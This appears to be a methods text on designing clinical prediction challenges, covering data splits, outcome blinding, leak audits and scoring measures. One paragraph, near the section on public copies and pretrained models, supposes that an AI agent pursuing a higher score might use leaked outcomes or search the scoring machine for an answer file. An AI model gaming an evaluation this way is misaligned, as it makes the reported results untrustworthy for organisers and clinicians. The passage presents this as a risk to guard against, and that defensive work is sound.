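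RADCURE's split was also easier than a real prospective test in one respect. The organisers used follow-up to April 2020, so the training set includes two-year outcomes for patients diagnosed shortly before the cut on 22 December 2013. A team working on that day would have had complete two-year outcomes only for patients diagnosed by 22 December 2011. No test outcome leaks this way, but the training data are up to two years more recent than they could be in real use, which probably inflates the models' measured performance if treatment is changing. *bioLeak* notes that some tasks need extra separation between the training and test periods. A two-year gap would have removed roughly 400 patients from RADCURE's training set. Keeping those patients but treating their follow-up as ending on the day of the cut would avoid that loss, and suits models that can learn from censored records.

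### Counting deaths to place the cut

The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the size of the smaller outcome group, which here was the 103 of 750 test patients who died within two years. The winning model's AUROC was 0.823, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.777 to 0.866, a width of about 0.09.

With 103 deaths and 647 survivors, the precision of the AUROC estimate depends mostly on the number of deaths. For a model with an AUROC of 0.823, a standard approximation gives a variance of about 0.066/d + 0.022/s, where d is the number of deaths and s the number of survivors. The deaths term makes up 95% of the total. Doubling the survivors would narrow the confidence interval by just over 1%, while doubling the deaths would narrow it by more than a quarter.

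If the death rate stays the same, the width shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths. Halving the deaths makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide, and halving the interval takes four times as many deaths. Starting from RADCURE's own interval gives these figures:

| Two-year deaths in the test set | Test patients needed at RADCURE's rate | Approximate width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
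| 50 | 365 | 0.128 |
| 103 | 750 | 0.089 |
| 200 | 1,460 | 0.064 |
| 400 | 2,910 | 0.045 |

The whole cohort had only 426 such deaths, too few for the test set in the last row. Even a test set with 200 would have taken nearly half of them from training. RADCURE's split left 323 deaths for training, a reasonable compromise if the aim is to tell good models from poor ones. Its test set is too small to separate models whose true scores differ by only 0.01, although comparing two models on the same patients is more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

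Organisers can choose the split date by starting at the latest index date that allows follow-up over the full prediction horizon and counting events backwards until the test set has enough. They then check that enough events remain for training. For RADCURE, with a two-year horizon and records to April 2020, the count would start at April 2018. This method uses the outcomes but no model's results, so it gives no entry an advantage. RADCURE's test set has 750 patients, 29% of the cohort. Because 750 is a round number, its organisers may have aimed for a number of patients rather than a number of events.

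If the test period starts too late, patients will not have enough follow-up to score long-term predictions. The diabetes study *Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons* (2026) reserved 2,007 patients admitted between January and July 2024 for a test on later patients. None of them could complete a year of follow-up, so the researchers used them to test predictions of readmission within 30 and 60 days, but could not test the one-year model this way.

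A related bias appears when organisers admit only cases that have finished. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) predicts dosing errors for whole clinical trials and uses only trials that have ended. When the researchers sorted them by start date, short and small trials filled the later sets, because long trials from the same period were still running. Sorting by completion date made the sets more alike. Patients, however, should be assigned by index date, because sorting by date of death would move people into the test set for having lived longer. The cohort should also end early enough for the full prediction horizon to pass for every patient.

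### Holding out a hospital

PhysioNet's 2026 contest has three training hospitals, one validation hospital and one test hospital. In *Age-Residualized Physiological Biomarkers and Gradient-Boosted Trees for Predicting Cognitive Impairment from Polysomnography*, Fischer, Boehi and colleagues held back a whole hospital rather than rely on a random split of the training patients. They explain that a random split would have tested their model only at hospitals it had been trained on, while the contest requires predictions at a new one.

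Ehrlich and colleagues, who entered as team OOM finder, started with the random split. All scores below are age-conditioned AUROCs.

| Ehrlich and colleagues' model | Team's own test | Hidden validation hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on 49 summary variables | 0.662 | 0.703 |
| Neural network on automated sleep annotations | 0.673 | 0.562 |
| Neural network on raw signals, random split | 0.804 | 0.612 |
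| Neural network on raw signals, one hospital left out at a time | 0.634 | 0.569 |

The raw-signal model built with the random split had the largest drop in performance, even though the team had already trained its signal-reading part on many kinds of recording from seven public sleep datasets. Its ordinary AUROC at the hidden hospital was still 0.785, but its age-conditioned score was only 0.612, so much of the remaining performance probably came from the effect of age.

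Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that summary variables transfer better between hospitals because they depend less on each laboratory's equipment. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the second model in the table had the lowest hidden score even though its annotations came from the same automated program as the summary variables. The regression was also heavily constrained, which limited how closely it could fit data from its training hospitals and may have mattered as much as the choice of inputs.

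The regression may have scored higher at the hidden hospital because the patients there were easier to rank, or by chance, rather than because it worked better on new patients. Fischer and colleagues estimated a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.84 for the centre they held back. That centre had 190 recordings and probably fewer than 20 positive patients, if its positive rate matched that of the full data. They therefore warn against reading much into differences of a few points, such as that between the 0.685 and 0.669 that two of their models scored on the official validation set.

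An interval calculated from one hospital's patients reflects only chance variation in which patients attended that hospital, not how the score would change at another. The score of Bao and Chatterjee's sleep model varied by about 0.09 across the three training hospitals, and testing more patients at a single hospital would not reveal that variation. A contest with one test hospital can establish which model did best there, but showing that the same model would win at most hospitals requires several test hospitals.

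*CRC-TrustBench* (2026) had enough sources to measure this. It tests diagnostic models that detect colorectal cancer from gut bacteria, using data from several studies and countries. The scores are ordinary AUROCs, averaged over the held-out studies or countries.

| Model | Random split | One study held out | One country held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised regression | 0.865 | 0.809 | 0.782 |
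| Boosted decision trees | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.821 |

For the decision trees, an interval that allows for differences between studies ran from 0.782 to 0.874. The regression's performance fell more than the trees' at each step. A contest that held out studies from the same countries as the training data would have revealed only part of the regression's weakness.

Holding out more hospitals leaves less variety in the training data. PhysioNet has five hospitals, and one of the three used for training, S0001, supplies 78% of the training patients. A team that leaves out each training hospital in turn must, in one round, train on the remaining 1,461 patients and test on S0001. The score from that round reflects the smaller training set as well as the change of hospital, so it may underestimate the performance of a model trained on all three.

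### Holding out a clinical trial

The 2015 Prostate Cancer DREAM Challenge held out one trial, ENTHUSE-33, for testing. Mogensen, Petersen and colleagues (2016) describe the data from a participant's perspective in *Survival prognosis and variable selection*. Teams trained on 1,600 men from ASCENT-2, MAINSAIL and VENICE. The organizers used 157 men from ENTHUSE-33 for the leaderboard and 313 for the final scoring, and withheld their survival times.

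| Trial | Patients | Known to have died | Aged 75 or over | Recorded as Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCENT-2 (training) | 476 | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| MAINSAIL (training) | 526 | 17% | 21% | 0% |
| VENICE (training) | 598 | 72% | 21% | 6% |
| ENTHUSE-33 (final scoring) | 313 | Withheld | 19% | 16% |

A much larger share of men died in VENICE than in the other trials, and its researchers followed them for much longer. Survival over time was similar in the three training trials. RADCURE's gap in total deaths likewise mostly reflected the length of follow-up. VENICE still strongly influenced the models because it supplied 65% of the deaths from 37% of the patients.

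The final test included 47 men from Asia and the Pacific, a region with no identified patients in the training data. A random split of all four trials would have divided these men between the training and test sets. Holding out a whole trial instead tested the models on an unfamiliar region, as a new trial with new recruiting centres would. But 47 men are too few to show how well a model works in that region, and most of the men in every trial were white.

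Mogensen and colleagues' survival forest, which combines many decision trees, performed better on the held-out trial than in cross-validation on the training trials. Its integrated AUC, which averages the AUROC over the follow-up period, was 0.78 on the held-out men and 0.70 in cross-validation. One likely reason is that the held-out data had fewer missing laboratory values. Scores also varied within the held-out trial, ENTHUSE-33. A reference model published before the contest scored 0.778 on the patients used in the second leaderboard round and 0.743 on those used in the final scoring. Mogensen and colleagues' own entries fell by almost the same amount, from 0.806 to 0.773. Without the reference model, this drop might have looked like overfitting. Organisers should therefore compare every entry with a baseline on the same patients, rather than compare the entry's scores on different patients.

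Whole trials are convenient to hold out because each has a written protocol and careful follow-up. However, splitting by trial cannot test the effect of restrictions that all the trials share. All the men received docetaxel as their first chemotherapy (Meier, Graw and colleagues, 2016, *An ensemble-based Cox proportional hazards regression framework for predicting survival*). Men who were too frail for a trial or on another drug were absent from both the training and test data.

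### Fixing the rule in advance

Organisers have to choose the random draw, cut date or held-back hospital that defines each split. If they choose after seeing how models perform, they can raise or lower the scores without changing any predictions. They can do this unintentionally, because someone who gets an odd result from the first split may look for a fault in it, find one and draw again, but would not have looked if the result had been pleasing.

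*CRC-TrustBench* shows how much a model's score can depend on the random split. Its researchers repeated the split 30 times, and the regression's AUROC ranged from about 0.79 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.842. The single split they had fixed beforehand gave 0.865. The paper reports that AUROC on a held-out study was 0.056 lower than on the fixed split, but only 0.033 lower than the mean. About two-fifths of the apparent loss therefore arose because the fixed split had, by chance, scored above the mean.

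RADCURE's organisers set the cut date in advance, and all participants agreed to the rules before the challenge started. Besides the date, a usable rule should define the event that counts as the index date and assign each person to only one set, however many tumours or hospital stays they have. It should also state the minimum number of events and what the organisers will do if a set falls short. The organisers can then compare the two sets and publish the differences, as in RADCURE's table. If the differences are large, the organisers should explain the scores with care but should not move the cut to remove them, because such differences are part of what a date-based split is meant to test.

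### How a split can fail

The most common mistake is to put the same patient in both the training and test sets. Suppose a man has a tumour of the larynx in 2010 and a new one in 2015. If the organisers split the data by tumour instead of by patient, his first record goes into the training set and his second into the test set. The training record then shows that he survived at least five years after 2010, and a model that matches the two records can use this information to predict his outcome, an advantage it would not have with a new patient.

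In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) use an intensive care dataset from Mannheim to predict the next day's answers to a questionnaire that doctors fill in about each patient. They found that the usual way of splitting the dataset, by hospital stay, had put 24 patients in both the training and test sets. The data identified stays but not people, so the researchers needed a separate table to link the stays to 2,694 people.

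Twenty-four shared patients may have little effect, but heavier overlap between training and test sets can change which method looks best. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) tested predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next 12 hours. It filled gaps in the measurements either by repeating the patient's last known value or by estimating the missing value with a model. Repeating the last value gave an AUROC 0.079 higher than estimation when the training data included other hours from the test patients, but only 0.006 higher when the test patients were new to the model. A value that persists for hours probably helps identify the patient, which lets the model match them to an outcome in its training data.

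Splitting by hospital can also leave the same patient on both sides of the split. Two of PhysioNet's five institutions, Beth Israel Deaconess and Massachusetts General Brigham, are in Boston, and one person could have had a sleep study at each. Organisers have to look for such patients before replacing names with random identifiers, because afterwards the two records look unrelated.

Repeated visits cause a different problem in date-based splits. Fracarolli and Riezler first assigned each Mannheim patient to a set by the date of their earliest record. A patient who first came in 2016 and returned in 2021 therefore added 2021 data to the training set, and the training and test periods overlapped by thirteen months. Fracarolli and Riezler fixed this by dropping the 38 patients (1.4%) whose records fell on both sides of a cutoff date.

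The repaired split had another problem, which was harder to avoid. Its training period ended in October 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic, while its test period began in December 2020 and fell entirely within the pandemic. Doctors recorded gut disorders in 27% of the training cases and 54% of the test cases. Fracarolli and Riezler therefore regard the result as a test of a large change in patients, not of elapsed time alone. Such a change need not alter the comparison between models, though. The best model's small advantage over a simple rule was almost the same as in the random split, 0.0020 against 0.0019 on the main measure.

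Altering dates to protect privacy can put patients in the wrong set if organisers do it before splitting the cohort by date. Suppose RADCURE's organisers had shifted each patient's date of diagnosis by up to a year in either direction, as PhysioNet did with its dates, with every shift equally likely, and then split the cohort at 22 December 2013 using the shifted dates. With about 200 diagnoses a year, about 50 patients from each side of the cutoff would have been put in the wrong set, and one in fifteen test patients would have been diagnosed in the training period.

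Larger date shifts destroy the order of patients altogether. MIMIC-IV, a widely used hospital database, shifts each patient's dates by a separate random amount, which preserves only the order of events within each patient's record. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild the order of patients from the anchor_year field, which the paper takes to be the real year of admission. According to the database's documentation, that field is also shifted and the real period is given only as a three-year range, so the rebuilt order may be wrong. Organisers who hold the original dates can avoid this problem by splitting the cohort before shifting the dates and telling participants only which set each patient is in.

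Hospitals also change how they record data. In August 2017 the Mannheim unit adopted a new version of its questionnaire, which let doctors mark an infection as "confirmed" as well as suspected. This new option made up 61% of the answers after the change. If the cohort had been split on that date, no model could have learned to give the most common answer in the test set. Organisers can find such changes by tabulating every variable by year before they fix the split date. They can then merge the old and new codes, drop the variable or choose a date that leaves both versions in the training set.

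Equipment needs the same check. RADCURE's images came from five scanner models, one of which took 1,653 of the 2,552 scans. If a hospital replaces a scanner near the split date, a fall in an image model's score may reflect the new machine more than any change in the patients. Equipment can differ even more between hospitals. One of PhysioNet's training centres lacked some of the usual electrodes, so Fischer and colleagues used only the two frontal channels of brain activity that every centre had. With the other channels included, a model could have identified that centre by its missing data and learned its share of positive patients, which differed widely between the training hospitals. That shortcut would raise the score in a random split but wouldn't help predict outcomes at a new hospital.

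## Keeping the test outcomes hidden

After splitting the cohort, organisers need predictions from people who do not know the test patients' outcomes. They can release the test data without the outcomes and collect predictions, keep all the test data and run participants' programs themselves, or collect predictions before the outcomes occur. With any of these methods, something else in the data may still reveal the outcomes.

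### Releasing the test inputs

Kazmierski and colleagues, who organised RADCURE, released the test patients' scans and clinical data only after model development had closed, and they withheld the survival times. The teams then sent back their predictions. The deadline was 25 July 2020, and the organisers took five days to score the entries.

Participants in this arrangement can see all the test patients' data except the outcomes, which lets them do things that a model in a clinic cannot. A team can compare the test patients with the training patients and choose the model that suits the new mix. A doctor on the team can also read the scans and adjust individual risks by hand, and the organisers will not know because they receive only the predicted risks. Releasing the inputs shortly before the deadline leaves little time for either. Publishing the code for every entry, as Kazmierski and colleagues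 did, also lets others check that it produces the submitted predictions.

Another weak point in RADCURE was that blinding depended on participants not looking patients up, since all the entrants belonged to the hospital group that held the records. Nothing suggests that anyone looked. Organisers in this position can remove hospital numbers and exact dates from the test files and monitor who opens those patients' charts.

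### Running participants' code on hidden data

PhysioNet keeps the test data and has teams submit their programs. According to its *Submission instructions for the 2026 Challenge*, each team puts its full code in a private online repository and gives the organisers access. The organisers download the code, build the software environment it needs and run it on their own machines or in the cloud. They use their own copy of the script that runs the trained model, so teams cannot change that step. They then publish each team's name and validation score. In the 2023 challenge on coma, each team chose one entry at the end, and PhysioNet ran only that entry on the test set.

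Participants see the training data, the file format and their validation scores, but nothing about individual test patients. They cannot adjust predictions by hand, and the organisers can rerun the same program later.

Some data owners would only agree to a challenge in which teams submit programs and the organisers run them on the hidden data. *A community challenge to predict clinical outcomes after immune checkpoint blockade* (Mason, Lapuente-Santana et al., 2024) describes a DREAM challenge on lung cancer that used confidential data from CheckMate 026, a trial comparing the immunotherapy drug nivolumab with chemotherapy. The organisers kept the whole data set for testing and provided no training data, so teams trained their models on public data. They could use an artificial data set in the same format to check that their programs ran. Fifty-one teams and eight individuals submitted 417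 models. Because teams submitted programs rather than predictions for the first trial's patients, the organisers were able to run the best ones on data from a second trial, CheckMate 227.

When organisers run the code themselves, participants can't see the test data, but their programs still can. If the training data contain a clue to the outcome, a program can learn it and use it on patients the participants have never seen, as Bao and Chatterjee's program did with recording dates in the 2026 contest. A program can also copy test data into an error message or send it over the internet. Organisers should therefore disconnect the machine from the internet, return only standard error messages and store the outcomes elsewhere.

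### Collecting forecasts before the outcomes happen

The TADPOLE Challenge, on the progression of Alzheimer's disease, protected its test outcomes from leaks by using outcomes that did not exist yet. It drew on the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study whose volunteers return for brain scans, memory tests and other measurements. *TADPOLE Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2018) set out the design before the test data arrived.

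Participants received past measurements from 1,667 people and had to make forecasts for the 896 whom the organisers expected to continue into the study's next phase. They forecast each person's diagnosis (normal, mild cognitive impairment or probable Alzheimer's disease), score on a cognitive test called ADAS-Cog13, and volume of the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that grow as the brain shrinks. Nobody knew when each person would next attend, so teams submitted monthly forecasts for the five years from January 2018. Each participant could submit up to three entries for the £30,000 prize fund, which closed to entries on 15 November 2017.

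The training data also included the test subjects' earlier records. This overlap suited TADPOLE's purpose, which was to help trials choose among people whose history doctors already know, though it would be a mistake in most contests. TADPOLE therefore did not test how well a model works on people absent from the training data. It also used only ADNI's volunteers. *Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models* later addressed this limit by testing strong algorithms on other data.

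In *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge* (2020), Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues report results for 92 algorithms from 33 teams. The table covers the forecasts that used each person's full history. The benchmarks are the organisers' baseline models. The last column gives the best of 100 forecasts that the organisers made by adding random noise to the simplest benchmark, which assumes that nothing changes after the last visit.

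| Outcome and measure | Best entry | Best ranked benchmark | Unranked benchmark | Best of 100 random forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, AUROC for three classes (higher is better) | 0.931 | 0.836 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| ADAS-Cog13, average error in points (lower is better) | 4.70 | 4.75 | 4.19 | 4.52 |
| Ventricles, average error as % of skull volume (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

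The best entries clearly beat the benchmarks on diagnosis and ventricle volume, but no single entry beat the best random forecast on the cognitive test.

The unranked benchmark had the lowest error on the cognitive test among the models in the table, but the organisers found it only during evaluation, by removing a genetic variable from an existing benchmark. They were right not to rank it, because they had the outcomes by then and could have tried several variants. The best entry performed about as well as the ranked benchmark.

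This design made the test set smaller and less predictable. The organisers had expected about 330 people to return, but only 219 had usable visits by the time of scoring. Of these, 18 had a worse diagnosis than at their last visit in the previous phase of the study. The diagnosis score therefore mostly reflects how well models recognised people whose condition had not changed, and is a weaker measure of how well they predict decline. People who were too ill to attend are also missing, and the organisers could not have corrected for this when they chose the 896.

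They hoped to evaluate the forecasts after a year but reserved the right to wait longer, and the published results use 18 months of follow-up. A cancer contest could take much longer. At RADCURE's rate of about 190 patients a year, recruiting 750 new ones would take about four years, and the last of them would need two more years of follow-up.

### Choosing between the arrangements

| | Release the inputs | Run the code | Forecast the future |
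|---|---|---|---|
| What participants see of the test patients | Everything except the outcomes | Nothing directly | Their history up to the deadline |
| Ways the outcomes can still leak | Clues in the inputs, public copies, looking patients up | Clues in the inputs, program output, badly stored outcomes | None before the deadline |
| Privacy | Test records go to participants | Test records stay with the organisers | Past records go to participants |
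| Main cost to organisers | Preparing a clean release | Computing time and help with failed programs | Following patients for longer |
| Delay before results | Days | Days or weeks | Often years |
| If an outcome proves wrong | Score the stored predictions again | Score the stored predictions again | Score the stored predictions again |
| If an input proves wrong | Ask every team for new predictions | Correct it and rerun the programs | Too late to ask for new forecasts |

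For hospital records, it is usually best for organisers to run participants' code themselves, because this protects privacy and lets them repair mistakes in the inputs. However, nobody outside the organising team can then inspect the test data. A participant who receives the test inputs may notice that 30 scans are upside down, whereas a program will make poor predictions for them. Organisers who keep the data therefore need to check it themselves.

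When teams forecast future outcomes, the organisers cannot see those outcomes either. Marinescu and colleagues point out that the organisers of earlier Alzheimer's contests already had the test data at launch, which could have biased the design. If the outcomes already exist, one person can hold them and take no part in writing the rules, building baseline models or answering teams' questions.

Organisers can also combine the two approaches by storing the submitted programs and running them on patients who arrive after the deadline. Participants never see the test patients' data, and neither they nor the organisers know the outcomes in advance. Results still take years, but the organisers can announce a winner based on existing patients in the meantime.

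### Why deleting the outcome column is not enough

In the 2008 KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining contest, participants had to find breast cancer in mammograms using data supplied by Siemens. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Each patient had an identification number that was supposed to be unrelated to the diagnosis but leaked information about it. The task was diagnostic, but the same leak could occur in a prognostic one.

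The winning team, from IBM and Tel Aviv University, plotted the patients' numbers and found three separate ranges. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, report that 36% of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000 had cancer. The rate was 1% for those between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7% for those above 4,000,000. In the highest range, all 18 patients with cancer but only three healthy patients had numbers below 4,870,000. A model using only these ranges would have had an AUROC of about 0.94 on the training patients, calculated from the published counts.

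The same pattern held in the test data. In one task, teams had to list as many healthy patients as they could, and a single patient with cancer on the list disqualified the entry. The team's models typically ranked a patient with cancer among the first 200 or so when they didn't use the numbers, but the first such mistake came at around 1,100 when they did. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin. Running participants' code on hidden patients would not have prevented this, because a program could have learned the ranges from the training set and applied them.

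The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to include more cancer cases. Removing the patient numbers would have hidden the most obvious trace of this, but traces also remained in the images. Perlich and colleagues used image measurements alone, taken only from suspicious spots that were not cancer, to predict a patient's number range. They identified the lowest range with an AUROC of 0.865 and the highest with 0.75. An ordinary image model could therefore partly recognise which group a patient came from and use that to predict cancer. Perlich and colleagues concluded that all the entrants had probably benefited without knowing it.

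**Missing values.** The same team won another contest that year, run by the data-mining section of INFORMS, a society for operations research. Participants had to identify which hospital patients had caught pneumonia during their stay. Diagnosis codes appeared in three of the four data tables, so the organisers had to remove those that revealed the answer. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, found that the deletions had left a recognisable pattern of gaps. They estimate that this pattern alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, while the runner-up's entire model scored 0.83. Their own entry scored 0.88. Their automated method matched that score without being directed to the gaps, so a team can exploit such a leak unknowingly.

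Deleting entries made after the index date can itself reveal a patient's outcome. For example, suppose the organisers delete patient 417's hospice referral of October 2013. If the field says "none" for every patient who was never referred, her blank reveals that she was dying. Organisers can avoid this by building every patient's record in the same way, using only what existed on the index date.

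Even when the test outcomes are hidden, the inputs can reveal them. The review *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) found that many studies had kept inputs that are part of the definition of the disease. A model given these inputs can reconstruct the diagnosis without predicting anything.

The order of files can reveal outcomes, because hospitals often export patients who had the outcome before those who did not. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) looked for such clues in six public mammography datasets. In one part of a Chinese database, the serial number in the patient identifier predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.99, because the records came in long runs with the same diagnosis. Giving patients new random numbers and shuffling the files removes this clue.

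An image's dimensions can reveal its label. In a Saudi dataset that Toufah and colleagues tested, dimensions alone separated normal scans from suspicious ones with an AUROC of 0.98. No suspicious image had the same dimensions as any normal one, probably because the two groups were exported differently. Resizing every image to the same dimensions removed that clue, but simple measures of sharpness and contrast still separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.85.

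Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found a similar problem in a popular collection of brain scans, whose images without tumours came from a separate source. They trained a model only on technical details such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of tumour and non-tumour images it classified correctly, was 0.959. The best of nine neural networks given the scans themselves reached 0.989. These networks were not given the technical details, but scans from different sources also differ in their pixels, so a high score on this collection cannot show whether a network has learned to recognise tumours or sources.

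### Public copies and pretrained models

A patient's outcome can also be available outside the challenge. Hospitals share data for many purposes, so a test scan may also appear in an older public collection with the patient's survival time. A participant who matches the two copies can find the outcome there.

New identifiers do not prevent this kind of matching. Vangala and colleagues studied a brain scan collection that had no patient identifiers, but they recovered some by matching its images to an earlier public release that included them. They traced 201 of the 1,600 test images to patients this way, and 192 of those came from patients who also had an image in the training set.

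Pretrained models make public copies of the test data harder to control. Teams adapt these models after they have been trained on other data, often a very large collection. If that collection included the test patients and their outcomes, the model may have learned the answers without the team knowing. ICBHI-CLASD's *CardioAge Challenge*, a 2026 contest to estimate people's age from heart tracings, bans pretrained models and outside data, and runs every entry without internet access. However, teams train their models before submitting them, so the organisers rely partly on a signed-off description of how each team trained its model. Organisers would have a stronger check if they trained every model themselves and inspected the code for stored weights.

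Banning outside data and pretrained models deprives teams of useful training data when a challenge has few patients to learn from. Ehrlich and colleagues, for example, pretrained their sleep model on seven public datasets before adapting it to PhysioNet's data. The DREAM lung cancer challenge depended entirely on outside data, which was reasonable because its test data were under embargo. If the test data have never left the hospital, organisers can usually allow pretrained models and ask teams to list what they used. If the data have been public in any form, a ban is safer but hard to enforce. TADPOLE avoided the problem because no model trained before its 2017 deadline could have used outcomes from 2018.

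AI agents, which can write and run code and search the web with little supervision, make both problems more urgent. An agent told only to raise its team's score may find a public copy of the outcomes and treat it as ordinary training data, or write a program that searches the scoring machine for an answer file. Contest rules should make teams responsible for what their agents do, but rules alone are weak protection. It is safer to make sure that there is no public copy or answer file to find.

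### An audit before release

Organisers can check for most of these leaks before the contest starts. The check requires the outcomes, so the person who holds them should run or supervise it.

The auditor trains a simple model to predict the outcome from things that should not matter: patient number, position in the file, file size, image dimensions, software version, date fields and which values are missing. This model excludes clinical facts such as age. Toufah and colleagues reported that age alone predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.68 in the Chinese database, but did not count this as a fault, because cancer risk depends on age. Training a second model on crude measures of the images or signals, such as average brightness, is also worthwhile, since these can reveal the source even after the headers have been removed.

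The auditor should test these models both within the training set and on the test set, because the results can differ. In a chest X-ray collection that Vangala and colleagues used for comparison, file details predicted the diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 within the training images, but only 0.496 on the official test images, which is no better than guessing. This leak would not raise anyone's final score, but it could still lead teams to build models that fail on the test set.

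Toufah and colleagues stop and investigate before training any other model if a check gives an AUROC above 0.60. This fairly low threshold proved useful with the Chinese database, where a check based on image texture scored only 0.63. Investigating that result drew their attention to how the database combined two groups of patients. Cancer was present in 51% of cases in one group and 98% in the other, and the group label alone gave an AUROC of 0.78.

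The right threshold also depends on the number of patients, because a random model's AUROC varies more widely around 0.5 in a small dataset. The table uses the formula given earlier for this spread.

| Patients with the outcome | Patients without it | Standard deviation by chance | Three standard deviations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.072 | 0.72 |
| 103 (RADCURE test set) | 647 | 0.031 | 0.59 |
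| 498 (PhysioNet 2026 training set) | 6,102 | 0.013 | 0.54 |

For a dataset of RADCURE's size, 0.60 is a sensible alarm threshold. For one of PhysioNet's size, even 0.55 would be very unlikely to arise by chance and should be explained. With only 20 cases, a score of 0.60 means little, and the auditor has to rely more on knowing how the files were produced. A high score does not prove that there is a fault. In a prognostic contest, for example, the year of diagnosis may predict survival because treatment improved, and a model may legitimately learn this. The organisers need to find out whether the score reflects a fault or a legitimate predictor.

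**Searching for duplicates and public copies.** Vangala and colleagues describe a simple method for finding duplicate images. They shrink each image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, adjust for overall brightness and contrast, and calculate the correlation between every pair, counting 0.98 or more as a match. With this method, they found that 460 of the 1,600 test images in the brain collection had a near-copy in the training set. Raising the threshold to 0.995 still left 432, which suggests that most were real copies. A common quick method, which reduces each image to a short code, wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in the chest X-ray collection, where the other checks found no duplicates.

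Auditors should run the same search against public datasets from the same hospital or on the same disease. For records without images, they can look for identical combinations of values, such as age, radiation dose and several blood results. If a test patient turns up in a public dataset, the organisers can remove that patient from the test set before the contest begins.

A model's score doesn't reliably show whether duplicates are present, because duplicates don't always inflate it. When Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 copied images from the test set, the average balanced accuracy of their nine networks rose by 0.009.

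**An outsider can try to recover the outcomes.** A fixed list of checks finds only the leaks that someone anticipated. Toufah and colleagues added their check on file order only after the part of the Chinese database with the revealing serial numbers had passed their planned checks on image size and texture. Organisers can give the exact files they plan to release to someone who had no part in preparing them, and ask them to work out the test outcomes by any non-medical means. A few days is reasonable, and the outsider may use an AI agent on the organisers' own machines. The person who holds the outcomes then scores the attempt.

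If the audit finds a leak, the organisers should trace its source, fix it and repeat the whole audit. Some datasets can't be fixed. In the Saudi dataset, Toufah and colleagues tried three standard ways of making the images comparable, and the lowest AUROC they obtained from non-medical clues was still 0.85. If nearly all the patients with the outcome entered the dataset by a different route from the others, the organisers need data from different patients.

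### When a test set is used up

A test set is no longer blind once model developers can see its outcomes. Kazmierski and colleagues (2023) direct readers to a public copy of the RADCURE data in The Cancer Imaging Archive. Anyone can now repeat the analysis, but results on the 750 test patients can no longer show that a new model would have won the challenge.

Suppose a researcher downloads the released data and makes 20 small variations on the model that came second, with an AUROC of 0.816. None is better than the original, but their scores on the test patients vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The best of the 20 will score about 0.825 on average, slightly above the winner's 0.823, so the researcher could report a new record without having improved anything. The training data of a model pretrained after the release may also include the test patients.

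A test set can also gradually become less useful while its outcomes are still hidden, because participants learn a little about them from every score. After the TADPOLE contest, its organisers kept a live leaderboard for the same 219 people. *Predicting Alzheimer's disease progression using deep recurrent neural networks* describes tuning a model in two ways and submitting both sets of predictions to the leaderboard. Its researchers saw the scores but not the outcomes. *Explainable AI toward understanding the performance of the top three TADPOLE Challenge* describes a later stage, when its researchers calculated the benchmark models' scores on the test set themselves, so the outcomes were by then available outside the organising team.

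Organisers should announce before the contest when they will retire the test set. They can publish the data afterwards so that others can check the results and train on more patients. They should also publish the list of test patients, so that later researchers can distinguish scores from the blind contest from those obtained after the release.

Organisers need new patients or a group they have kept back to run another blind test. Splitting RADCURE's test set in two would have left only about 50 deaths in each half, too few to tell good models apart, so its organisers would have to wait for new patients.

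## Choosing the scoring measures and fixing the rules

Organisers need a formula that ranks participants by comparing their predictions with the hidden outcomes. In a close contest, the formula can determine who finishes ahead, so organisers should publish it before anyone submits.

### Five measures on six patients

Suppose models X and Y each estimate the risk that six invented patients will die within two years.

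| Patient | What happened | Risk from X | Risk from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Died at 5 months | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | Died at 30 months | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C | Died at 20 months | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| D | Alive when last seen at 60 months | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| E | Died at 40 months | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| F | Alive when last seen at 28 months | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At a two-year horizon, A and C count as deaths and the other four as survivors.

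**AUROC** = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × pairs tied) / (d × s), where d is the number of deaths, s is the number of survivors, and each pair contains one patient who died and one who survived. X ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly but wrongly ranks B above C, so its AUROC is 0.875.

**Average precision** is Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ, calculated after sorting the patients from highest risk to lowest. Rₙ (recall) is the share of all deaths that appear among the top n patients, and Pₙ (precision) is the share of those n patients who died. X ranks the two patients who died, A and C, first and third, where precision is 1 and 2/3. Its average precision is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or 0.833.

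Average precision depends on how common the outcome is. If there were ten copies of each survivor, X's AUROC would still be 0.875, but its average precision would fall to 0.583. Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of patients with the outcome, which was 0.14 in RADCURE's test set. The winner's 0.505 was therefore a good result, but guessing would score about the same if half the patients had died.

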